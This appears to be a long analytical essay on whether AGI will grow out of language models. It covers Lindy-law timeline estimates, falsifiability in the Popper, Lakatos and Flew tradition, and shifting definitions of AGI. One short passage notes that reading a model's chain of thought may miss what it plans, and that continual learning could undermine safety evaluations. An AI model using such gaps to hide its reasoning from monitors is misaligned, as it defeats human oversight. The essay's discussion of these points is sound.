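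Marcus's 2018 suggestion that hybrids "may" be the right move broadly came true, and it was bolder than it sounds now, given what Hinton was saying. But it would have been hard to prove wrong, because he wrote only "may" and because hybrids include everything from a symbolic planner to a chatbot with a calculator. Both sides can also claim the same success. Sumers and colleagues would call a language model with a shell and a test suite an extended language model, and Marcus would call it neurosymbolic. Marcus's bets are easier to score because they have agreed terms.

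In 2025 Marcus wrote that a language model probably belonged somewhere in the next generation of AI, but that leaving it "at the core may be a mistake". The language model is still at the core of Claude Code, because it chooses the steps and writes the repairs. Marcus's follow-up singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive, but 4.6 is the version number of an Anthropic language model, and the Claude Code release that leaked was 2.1.88.

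## The case that the label matters less than the distance

Claude Code can do the same things today whether it is called an extended language model or a neurosymbolic system. People argue about the label partly because they treat it as a guide to when AGI will arrive. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote that if larger language models keep getting better, there is reason to expect powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner, and that if they don't, the path to AGI looks much longer.

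In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the second half of this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models can never become AGI and that AGI will require a new paradigm. He then asks how new that paradigm would have to be and how long inventions of that size usually take.

### A family tree of inventions

Alexander lists the discoveries that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chains of thought in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot and a much older one with other descendants of the perceptron. The question is then how recent an ancestor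 AGI will share with Claude.

He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. As he reads them, LeCun thinks the field went wrong at the transformer, so AGI could still develop from deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus had told him much the same in an earlier exchange. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered his own question with "Probably so."

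The tree suits LeCun's view better than Marcus's, because each branch has one parent and a hybrid has two. If a language model were joined to a symbolic planner, the language model would share nearly everything with Claude, and the planner would share almost nothing. Knowing the date of their common ancestor wouldn't help us judge how hard it is to join them.

Several readers also objected to drawing conclusions about artificial networks from brains. Brains apparently don't learn by backpropagation, the method that traces errors back through a network's layers, and people can sometimes learn from a single example. Alexander replied that both kinds of network consist of many connected nodes whose connections change in response to data, which makes them the same type of thing, just as coal and nuclear plants are both power plants. But an engineer who could build a coal plant in 1900 was still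 far from being able to build a nuclear one. If the label "language model" is a poor guide to distance, "neural network" may be too.

### From the tree to a date

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the rule to the journalist Albert Goldman's commentary on show business about sixty years ago.

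A simple assumption reproduces Alexander's figures. Suppose $t$ years have passed since the last paradigm and $S$ years remain until the next, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between them. The fraction of the gap already behind us, $t/(t+S)$, is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than $s$ years exactly when this fraction is less than $t/(t+s)$, so

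$$P(S>s)=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

Setting the probability to one half gives the median wait, $s=t$. Setting it to three quarters gives the 25th percentile, $s=t/3$, by which time there is a one-in-four chance that the paradigm has arrived. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the median is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is about five.

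Alexander concludes that even people who expect a paradigm shift of this size should give it a 25% chance of coming within three to five years. Many people who believe in language models expect AGI in about the same time.

The table applies the same formula to two other entries on his list and adds the other end of the range.

| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance it comes within | 50% chance it comes within | 25% chance it takes longer than |
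|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The last column matters as much as the third. Anyone who accepts a one-in-four chance of a successor to the transformer by 2029 on these grounds must also accept a one-in-four chance that none appears until after 2053. These odds are enough to support Alexander's main point, that needing a new paradigm doesn't justify assigning AGI to some vague distant future, but they don't support confidence that AGI will come soon.

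### How much the calculation can bear

Each of Alexander's estimates rests on one number, the time since the last advance of a given kind. A reader tried the rule on his own list. In 2007, forty years after the perceptron, it would have put the median wait for the next breakthrough at another forty years, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011, the median would have been one year, but the transformer arrived six years later. These misses show how much the forecast depends on when somebody makes it. They don't refute the rule, because its ranges are wide. In 2007, it would have given a breakthrough by 2010 a probability of about 7%, which is too high to rule one out.

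Defenders of Lindy's law said it is meant for cases where we know almost nothing else. For example, a video game player who is waiting for an enemy to drop a rare item, and doesn't know how rare it is, should expect a longer wait the longer nothing happens. But we do know other things about AI, including how long earlier gaps between breakthroughs lasted. Alexander answered that he was trying to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, giving recent ones more weight because conditions may have changed. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but doing so is different from applying Lindy's law.

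Alexander's estimate for the early end of the range holds up fairly well under a different method. One reader worked out that the advances on his list came about fourteen years apart on average. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, with an average gap of $m$ years, there is a 25% chance of one within $m\ln(4/3)$, or about $0.29m$ years. For a fourteen-year gap that is four years, close to Alexander's figure. If we count only the perceptron, deep learning and the transformer, the average gap is 25 years and the result is about seven years.

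Alexander's arithmetic is more sensitive to what counts as a paradigm. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* lists defining the thing among the difficulties of using the rule for prediction, along with choosing what proportion to apply and how often to update. Some readers of Alexander's post wanted to add backpropagation in the 1980s, which would break up the 43-year gap before deep learning. Others thought the transformer was only a clever improvement on earlier networks, since researchers had introduced attention, its main ingredient, three years before. One reader argued that the brain is efficient because it is analogue, and that matching it would take a bigger change than digital computing, which would put the next paradigm about 80 years away. The arithmetic can't settle these disputes because it converts a view about the size of the missing idea into a date, and Alexander and the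 sceptics disagree about that size.

He also assumes that the next paradigm will be the one that works. Suppose new paradigms still arrive at a constant rate, and we consider the same period, in which one has a 25% chance of appearing. If only half of such paradigms would be good enough for AGI, the chance of a suitable one falls to about 13%. If AGI needs two in succession, it falls to about 3%. Hassabis allowed for either one or two breakthroughs, and which of these is right greatly affects the chance of AGI in the next few years. One sceptic suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that we could be 20 to 100 paradigms away.

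### What happens when an old paradigm runs out

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law predicts. Later ideas may be harder to find, but far more people are looking for them, and AI systems will increasingly help. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. One reader doubted this because researchers also had to run many experiments, often one after another. The reader guessed that the same work would still have taken at least a couple of years with today's computers.

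Alexander goes further and argues that AI companies won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving, but that if progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. On this view, progress will then resume from the same point and at the same rate, so the best forecast comes from extending the trend in language models, even if they never reach AGI.

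One of Byrnes's critics applied this reasoning to continual learning, which the critic thought was by now limited more by practicality and economics than by technology. The critic expected companies to find it far more attractive if gains from their current approach began to dwindle. A company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning, and each customer's version would have to start again after an upgrade. This plausibly explains why nobody sells a system that keeps learning, but the explanation would be just as plausible if nobody knew how to build one, so the absence of a product is poor evidence for either view.

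Other readers asked why a replacement should arrive just when the industry needs one, given that Alexander's list contains a gap of 43 years. Alexander replied by pointing to an older argument that paradigms tend to appear once there is enough computing power for them. A reader who looked up that argument found little support for it, and replied that people could have adopted backpropagation at least a decade earlier and that a shortage of computing power didn't explain the delay.

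Alexander may be half right, judging by a separate debate on LessWrong. One participant argued that big advances rarely come from improving the best existing technology, just as cars didn't come from breeding better horses. He expected AGI to come from a line of research now out of favour. His opponent agreed that the lineage often changes, but said that performance usually doesn't jump at that point. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators sometimes contaminated the ice with ammonia. The first participant suggested that this is because a new technology starts out bad and becomes commercially viable at about the moment it overtakes the old one.

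If so, a successor to the language model would start roughly where language models stopped, as Alexander says. But this follows from how buyers choose between technologies, so it applies only once they have a successor to choose. The wait for one could be months or decades.

Some people aren't waiting for progress in language models to stall before trying something else. One reader listed four prominent researchers, including LeCun and Sutskever, who had each raised more than a billion dollars for companies that the reader said were not based on language models. Another reader doubted that description because outsiders didn't know what most of these companies were making.

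### What a training objective settles

People also use the label "it only predicts the next token" to decide what a system can do. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can decide to be celibate. Alexander also cites predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns during life by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. This is similar to how a language model learns from text. The argument doesn't depend on this theory, because the evolutionary example makes the same point.

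His best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic who studied how Claude predicts the end of a line in a page of text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that with how many will fit. Using a separate dimension of its internal state for every possible count would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line. A single number that grows with the count would need only one, but the network can't handle such fine differences in one value. The model learned a solution in between, which nobody could have worked out from the training objective. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares quantities by, roughly speaking, rotating one curve against another.

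So a network trained to predict text isn't necessarily limited to shallow prediction. It still may not have learned enough for general intelligence, and Alexander allows that some differences between its algorithms and ours may be important. The argument also doesn't answer Byrnes's objection to frozen weights, which would apply whatever the network's training objective.

The argument is also a problem for anyone who concludes that o3 stopped being a language model because reinforcement learning gave it a new objective. If the objective doesn't determine what a system is, changing the objective doesn't automatically make the system something else. That conclusion needs evidence that the network now works differently.

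### Humans, culture and the moon

The label can also depend on where people draw the boundary of the system. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tackled ARC-AGI-1 with a program search in which a language model wrote the candidate programs. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (JWS, 2024) discusses Chollet's doubts from a sceptical position. JWS argued with Greenblatt on the Effective Altruism Forum about the result, and said it was not "an LLM solution", because it also needed Greenblatt's scaffolding and a program search.

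Greenblatt found this a strange place to draw the line and replied with an imaginary dialogue. A sceptic claims that humans aren't really intelligent and will never do anything as impressive as sending someone to the moon. When told that humans did this in 1969, the sceptic answers that it was humans plus culture, organisations and science. The other speaker points out that the project would have failed without the humans, and the sceptic replies that it would also have failed without the culture and organisations. The other speaker is happy to call the whole thing "humans+etc" and asks what a large group of smart humans, organised in some fairly straightforward way, will be unable to do in the next fifteen years.

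JWS didn't find the sceptic's position absurd. Distributed cognition is a serious theory, which holds that thinking can be spread over several people and their tools. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. JWS also brought up CICERO, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy. It uses a language model to negotiate with the other players and a separate planner for strategy, and few people would call it a language model. JWS admitted that the line was blurry, but thought that at some point the scaffolding becomes the main thing and the model is just a component.

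The moon analogy has another weakness. Humans created the culture and organisations that took them to the moon, but Greenblatt designed the program search in his system, not the language model. The analogy fits better when a model writes much of its own harness, as Claude apparently has for Claude Code.

JWS's more practical reason for keeping the categories apart was that scaling up a language model is easier to imagine than scaling up a system that merely includes one. Greenblatt's partial answer was to keep his method and put in the best model available two years later. That should work for his system, because the program search relies on few assumptions about the puzzles and a better model would write better programs. It would work less well for CICERO, where a better language model might negotiate more cleverly but the planner would still work only for Diplomacy. Both systems combine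 a language model with something else, so neither "LLM" nor "not an LLM" captures this difference. The difference is whether improving the general-purpose part improves the whole system, and on how many kinds of task.

Greenblatt accepted that real sceptics, unlike the one in his dialogue, often name things they expect such systems to fail at, and JWS then gave a list.

### Decisions that depend on the architecture

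Whether AGI will have a language model at its core matters a great deal for some purposes, such as safety research. Developers can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful, though the text may not reflect everything the network does. LeCun's proposed system would plan by predicting abstract representations, so there might be no text to read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has warned that real continual learning would also undermine safety evaluations that assume frozen weights. One of Alexander's readers concluded more generally that anyone who expects a new paradigm should be sceptical of preparations tailored to language models or to the companies that now lead in them.

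Investors have a similar problem. The data centres now being built are designed for the calculations that transformers need, and another reader questioned whether they would suit a new paradigm, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic would be well placed to exploit one. Even if Alexander is right about when AGI will arrive, investors could lose money by buying shares in the wrong company.

Forecasts that extend a trend depend on the architecture. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that we can follow straight lines on graphs to AGI within a few years. It concludes that if language models have a fundamental limitation that scaffolding can't fully overcome, we should be sceptical of such arguments. JWS made the same complaint about Tom Davidson's forecasting model for the funder Open Philanthropy. The model assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving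 and scaling up current approaches, without discovering new paradigms.

Needing a new idea doesn't necessarily make AGI more distant. In *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a forum discussion of Chollet's views, one participant suggested that we might already have more than enough computing power and data, and be waiting for "one clever idea" that could come tomorrow. Someone who believes this and someone who trusts the trend in language models could both put the chance of AGI within five years at 25%. If language models then stopped improving for two years, the person who trusted the trend would have to lower that estimate, but the other would have no reason to.

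## When a change of definition makes a claim untestable

A forecaster who is waiting for a clever idea makes no prediction about the trend in language models, which is fair but makes the forecast hard to test. People can also make a testable claim untestable afterwards by redefining its terms, and in this dispute both "language model" and "AGI" are easy to redefine.

Put briefly, sceptics claim that no language model will be AGI, and proponents claim that a language model can be extended into AGI. These claims differ in logical form, so people can evade the evidence against each in different ways.

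### What would refute each claim

Let $L(x)$ mean that $x$ is a language model, $A(x)$ that $x$ is an AGI, and $x+e$ the system that results from adding the extensions $e$ to $x$. The sceptics' claim is on the left and the proponents' on the right:

$$\forall x\,\big(L(x)\rightarrow \neg A(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,\exists e\,\big(L(x)\wedge A(x+e)\big)$$

A single language model that is an AGI would prove the proponents right and refute the sceptics, but no number of failures could do the reverse, because an extension that nobody has tried might still work.

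The two formulas can both be true. If "language model" means the network alone, it might be that no network reaches AGI by itself but one does with a memory and tools. To deny the proponents' claim, a sceptic has to predict that no extension of any language model will be an AGI, which is a much bolder prediction.

The sceptics' formula is logically equivalent to "no AGI is a language model". As a prediction, that is just as testable as the original. But if someone uses it as a rule for classifying systems, so that being an AGI is enough to show that a system isn't a language model, nothing could contradict it.

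The proponents' claim can be proved false only if it includes a deadline, a budget and a list of permitted additions. Without a deadline, proponents can answer every failure with "not yet". Without a budget, the claim may already be trivially true. Schuurmans showed that a language model with an external memory can run any program, so if some program would be an AGI, a present-day model could run it, given enough memory and time. A testable version is that somebody will extend a language model into an AGI by 2032, for less than $100 billion, adding only further training, saved text, search and code execution. If nobody does, this version is false, though the claim without limits could still be true.

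Failures can still be evidence without being a refutation. Suppose a proponent gives a 50% chance that some affordable extension would work, and thinks that if there is one, researchers have a 20% chance of finding it each year. After five years without success, Bayes's theorem lowers the 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^5}{0.5\times 0.8^5+0.5}\approx 25\%$$

If the chance of finding it were 2% a year, the estimate would fall only to 47%. A proponent who never states a rate doesn't have to lower the estimate by any particular amount.

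### A language model that does nothing

If an accountant keeps a chatbot open in a browser tab but never types anything into it, the two together form a system that contains a language model and has general intelligence, but nobody would call this a success for language models. Replacing the accountant with an AGI built to LeCun's design makes the system wholly artificial, and it then satisfies the proponents' formula, with the chatbot as $x$ and LeCun's machine as $e$. Without a further condition, the claim that a language model can be extended into AGI follows from the claim that AGI is possible.

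The missing condition is that the language model must contribute. One could require that the system stop being an AGI when somebody removes the language model. This excludes a system whose chatbot is idle, but it gives full credit to a language model that only translates between English and a planner that does all the reasoning, and no credit to one that does excellent work but has a spare component that could take over. A better test is how much of the system's success depends on the language model, and on how many kinds of task. Anyone who claims that the language model will be the core of an AGI is claiming that much of the system's success will depend on it, on many kinds of task.

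Sceptics can also make their claim untestable, by narrowing the definition of a language model. Suppose a network passes every test for AGI on its own, while connected to a calculator it never uses. A sceptic who thinks any attached tool stops a system from being a language model could deny that a language model had passed. Marcus comes close to this when he counts a word filter as a reason to call GPT-4 impure.

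Crediting the whole system avoids some of these arguments. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro distinguishes five things that people call an LLM: a pretrained network, a chat-tuned model, a system with tools, a system in which people and a model work together, and a product that combines several of these. He makes his strongest claims of intelligence about the last three and very few about the pretrained network. This is consistent, but a system's success is then little evidence about the network inside it, and when people are part of the system, the success may be due to them.

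### Ways to rescue a claim

Suppose a critic writes in 2026 that no language model will be AGI and agrees to a test. To count as AGI, a system must learn thirty unfamiliar office jobs, each within a month, as well as a new employee would. In 2031 a system called Clerk passes. Clerk is a language model with a notebook, a search engine and a code interpreter. The critic replies that Clerk isn't a language model.

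The philosopher Karl Popper discussed this kind of reply in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He listed four ways to bring any theory back into agreement with the facts, and called them conventionalist stratagems, after the view that the laws of nature are conventions we choose. The critic could use all four:

- add a hypothesis, such as that Clerk had already practised the thirty jobs in training
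- change a definition, so that Clerk is no longer a language model
- question the experiment, perhaps because Clerk's maker paid the examiners
- question the competence of the theorists on the other side

Popper admitted that we can't tell from a theory's logical form whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on how people treat it when evidence contradicts it. He therefore proposed rules for a theory's defenders. They may add a hypothesis if the theory then rules out more. The hypothesis about practice meets this rule because it implies that Clerk will do badly at thirty new jobs, which the examiners can check. Defenders may also change a definition if the change is useful, but they must do so openly and then test the theory again as if it were new. Under these rules, the critic may decide that a network with a notebook isn't a language model, but the claim of 2026 has then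 failed, and the critic has a new claim that has yet to pass any test.

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) argued that the early predictions of Marx's theory of history about the coming revolution were testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He proposed settling beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He didn't think untestable ideas were worthless, since many scientific theories grew out of them. The claim that a language model can be extended into AGI, with no limit on the extensions allowed, may likewise be useful to researchers looking for something to build, even though it is a poor prediction.

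Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, gives a now well-known example of this change of definition. A Scot reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in the London suburb of Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about the even worse behaviour of Mr Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen. He ought to withdraw his claim, but instead he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing, using "true" only to exclude MacSporran. A critic who says after Clerk's success that no *pure* language model could have done it is changing the definition in the same way, unless "pure" already had a meaning in 2026 that excluded notebooks.

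An earlier essay by Antony Flew fits the proponents better. It opens with a parable, reprinted in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, about two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must look after it. They keep watch, then put up a fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody comes. The believer decides the gardener is invisible and has no scent. The other explorer eventually asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

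Suppose Clerk had failed its test. A proponent could say that it needed a better memory. If a version with a better memory also failed, the proponent could blame too little training, and then the wrong planner. Any one of these explanations may be right, but if they never end, the claim becomes untestable, which Flew called death by a thousand qualifications. *Antony Flew on Religious Language* quotes him asking religious believers what would have to happen to count as a disproof. If a proponent answered that ten years of well-funded work without progress would count, the claim would be testable again.

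Lakatos wanted revised theories to predict something new. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) examines how mathematicians exclude counterexamples by definition. In it, a class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since $8-12+6=2$. A student then suggests a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside, which gives $16-24+12=4$. A classmate calls this a monster, not a polyhedron, and proposes a new definition that excludes it. More counterexamples lead to more definitions, which save the formula but don't explain why it holds for some solids and not for others.

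Lakatos thought it better to look for the step in the proof that fails for the monster. The proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The class can therefore restrict the formula to solids that can be flattened this way. The proof provides a reason for the restriction, which also helps to identify other exceptions, such as a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the formula gives 0.

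The critic can treat Clerk in the same way, by going back to the argument that no language model would be AGI. If it was Byrnes's argument about frozen weights, we need to know whether Clerk's weights stayed frozen. If Clerk retrains itself every night, the argument never applied to it, so the critic has a good reason not to count Clerk as a counterexample. The critic should then also predict that Clerk will fail to learn new jobs once somebody switches off the retraining. If the weights were frozen all along, the argument is mistaken whether or not the critic still calls Clerk a language model.

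### Dropping the word

David Chalmers, in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, proposed a test for whether people disagree about more than a word. They stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a statement they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

Suppose the critic and a proponent stop using the term "language model". They agree that Clerk contains a network that its developers first trained to predict text, that it keeps notes, and that it learned the thirty jobs. They may still disagree about questions that experiments can answer, such as whether Clerk would have passed if somebody had erased its notes every evening, or whether the same tools would work with a much weaker network. If they agree on how all such experiments would turn out, their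 only remaining disagreement is about what to call Clerk.

Chalmers thought some verbal disputes matter. A name matters if a law or a contract uses it. In Scientific American, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Pei Wang warn that the choice of definition could affect how AI policies work. Wang says it could also affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

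The test is harder to apply to words such as "understanding", because people tend to replace them with equally disputed words, such as "thought" or "meaning". Chalmers allowed that some concepts may be too basic to express in other words. Gilestro is stricter and accepts "real understanding" as part of a theory only if it would change what we observe or can explain.

### Whales and true Scotsmen

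If someone says that all fish breathe through gills and a friend objects that whales don't, the reply that whales aren't fish is correct, even though it has the same form as the Scotsman's reply. Zoologists have many reasons to class whales with mammals, including warm blood, milk and the bones in their flippers, and the classification lets them predict features of a species that nobody has dissected yet. The patriotic Scot has no such reasons for excluding MacSporran, and his definition doesn't help him predict anything else about true Scotsmen.

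Excluding a system from the class "language model" can be legitimate, even after the system has succeeded. Whoever excludes it needs a reason that would still apply if the system had failed, and has to admit that the old claim, as people understood it, was wrong. It also helps if the new definition leads to predictions. For example, someone who excludes reasoning models might predict that they will keep improving at tasks with checkable answers but improve little at anything else.

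Gilestro sets three conditions for a sceptic's standard of intelligence. It must include a test that somebody could run, the sceptic must accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must name the test before the evidence arrives. The last condition is too strict if taken literally, because a success sometimes shows that a test was bad. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. They say that such systems exploited superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. People can check that explanation by repeating the test with better judges.

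Gilestro accepts that one change of criterion may be reasonable and objects only when critics change their criteria wholesale. He thinks any one of three other faults is enough to condemn a position: no evidence would count against it, the quality it says is missing can't be observed, or its conclusion follows from what the system is, whatever the system does. Byrnes argues from the way language models work, which resembles the last fault, but he has also described an experiment, the linear algebra test, whose result could count against his argument.

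### How the meaning of "AGI" has moved

Either side can also save its claim by changing the meaning of "AGI" instead of "language model". In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would, among other things, read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. According to Scientific American, "AGI" became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field focused too much on single tasks such as chess. Robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry, and common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. According to Mitchell, the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

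In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus accuses others of moving the goalposts. In May 2023 he defined AGI as any flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" those of humans. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term, approved the wording, and Marcus says he has kept to it. He lists four ways others have since departed from it. Some define AGI by the economic value of its work. Some define it by profit, and he cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a threshold of $100 billion. Others declare that existing systems already qualify, or write about AGI without defining it.

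His objection to the profit threshold is hard to answer, because the iPhone would have qualified as AGI long ago by that measure. He also has a good argument against defining AGI by economically valuable work, because a collection of specialised systems, one for each job, could meet that standard without any of them being general. But he presents that definition as part of a drift that began after February 2023, when OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company didn't adopt it in response to the shortcomings of chatbots. He can still fairly complain that OpenAI was using two definitions that don't match.

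Marcus has kept his wording fixed, but it isn't precise enough to settle a dispute, because "comparable" leaves open how many mistakes a system may make, and on which tasks. The examples he and Ernest Davis published in 2023 are more useful. They include following the plot of a film, cooking in a stranger's kitchen, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

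In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They begin by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then remove requirements that they think no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every subject.

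Johnson, summarising the argument for the university, writes that the researchers assess evidence at three levels, much as we would with a person. The lowest level covers ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The expert level includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. Around the time of their discussions, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

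Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some replies by proponents of the view that language models have general intelligence. They grant that the models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require the ability to move, since physical limitations didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent.

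Philosophers who commented on the site were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story thought the definition changed during the article. The article first measures a system against what humans can do, but when critics mention the body, Chen and colleagues call that standard anthropocentric. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain where cognition ends, which is much of what the dispute is about.

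Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. A big enough table could list a suitable reply to every possible message, and looking up entries takes no intelligence. Such a table could never exist in practice, because with 50 characters to choose from, there are about $10^{170}$ possible messages of just 100 characters, far more than the atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't affect the conceptual point, and adds that language models show that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being so large. But the article disputes his assumption that language models are unintelligent.

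He also argues, more convincingly, that knowing how something came about should affect what we infer from its appearance. Anyone can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, unless they have heard that someone nearby makes good imitations. Gilestro agrees that what we know about a system's mechanism should count alongside its behaviour, but he thinks this evidence increasingly favours the models.

In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI and mistaken test scores for general intelligence. They cite a study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models gave confident ratings while people tended to withhold judgement.

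The reply cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as the historical standard. Gilestro cites the same definition and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, so a change of definition can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. The definition concerns what an agent achieves and doesn't mention how, which makes it an awkward basis for the reply's complaint that people judge intelligence too much by behaviour. How a system works could still matter as evidence of how it will behave in untested environments. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of.

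| Standard | What it asks for | Does it require a body? | Does it require autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's machine (1970) | Everyday human skills of many kinds | Yes | Not stated |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | No | Partly, since an agent pursues goals |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Only if most such work needs one | Yes |
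| Marcus (2023) | Flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability at a human level | Not in the wording, though cooking is one of his tests | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | The range and skill of a well-educated adult | No | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | The breadth and depth of an individual human | No | No |

Chalmers's test separates the verbal part of this dispute from the factual part. Without the term "AGI", Chen and colleagues and their critics could probably agree that current models seldom act without a request, and on that point would disagree only about whether it disqualifies the models from being called AGI. They would still disagree about how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations, which is a question of fact.

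If we accept Chen and colleagues' definition, the claim that no language model will be AGI is already false, and proponents are right that language models can become AGI, without any further extension. But accepting the definition doesn't change what the models can do. GPT-5, for instance, still has the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it for long-term memory storage.

### A system that takes over the world and still isn't AGI

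Chen and colleagues count a system as an AGI because of what it can do. One participant in a LessWrong discussion instead judged systems by the algorithm they use. He believed that there is a correct algorithm for general intelligence, which humans use, and that a language model only approximates it. So he wrote that even if language models automated AI research and eventually produced something capable of killing everyone, which he thought possible but unlikely, the result would not be an AGI.

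Another participant asked why anyone would define AGI by its internals, and suspected the other of moving the goalposts. The other replied by comparing language models to a Taylor polynomial, a simple formula that approximates a more complicated function near one point. For example, $1-x^2/2$ approximates $\cos x$ near zero. At $x=0.1$, both are about 0.995, but at $x=3$ the cosine is about −0.99 and the polynomial is −3.5. Someone who has only seen values near zero could easily mistake one for the other.

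The comparison implies that language models will do well near their training data and go badly wrong far from it. The sceptic also inferred that an approximation would need more computation and would be brilliant at some problems and hopeless at others. He thought the length of task that models can complete might stay on its current trend, whereas true general intelligence would make it grow faster and faster. He added that two kinds of system could behave alike for a thousand years and diverge after a hundred thousand, which nobody will be able to check.

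His claim remains testable under his restricted use of "AGI", because some of what he expects can turn out false. It would become untestable if models did well far from their training data and he then called them better approximations. His questioner ended the argument over the word by giving his own meaning of "AGI" a subscript, as Chalmers recommends. The questioner proposed counting any software that could cause human extinction despite human resistance. Somebody pointed out that this would include a simple program for steering an asteroid into the Earth. Without the word, the two still disagreed about whether general intelligence is one thing with a correct form or a loose name for many different algorithms.

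### Whether AGI research is degenerating

In a 2026 essay submitted to LessWrong, the independent researcher Longmire argues that the shifting definitions of AGI are themselves evidence of what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme. Longmire disclosed that he had used AI to help draft the essay, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it for that reason, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

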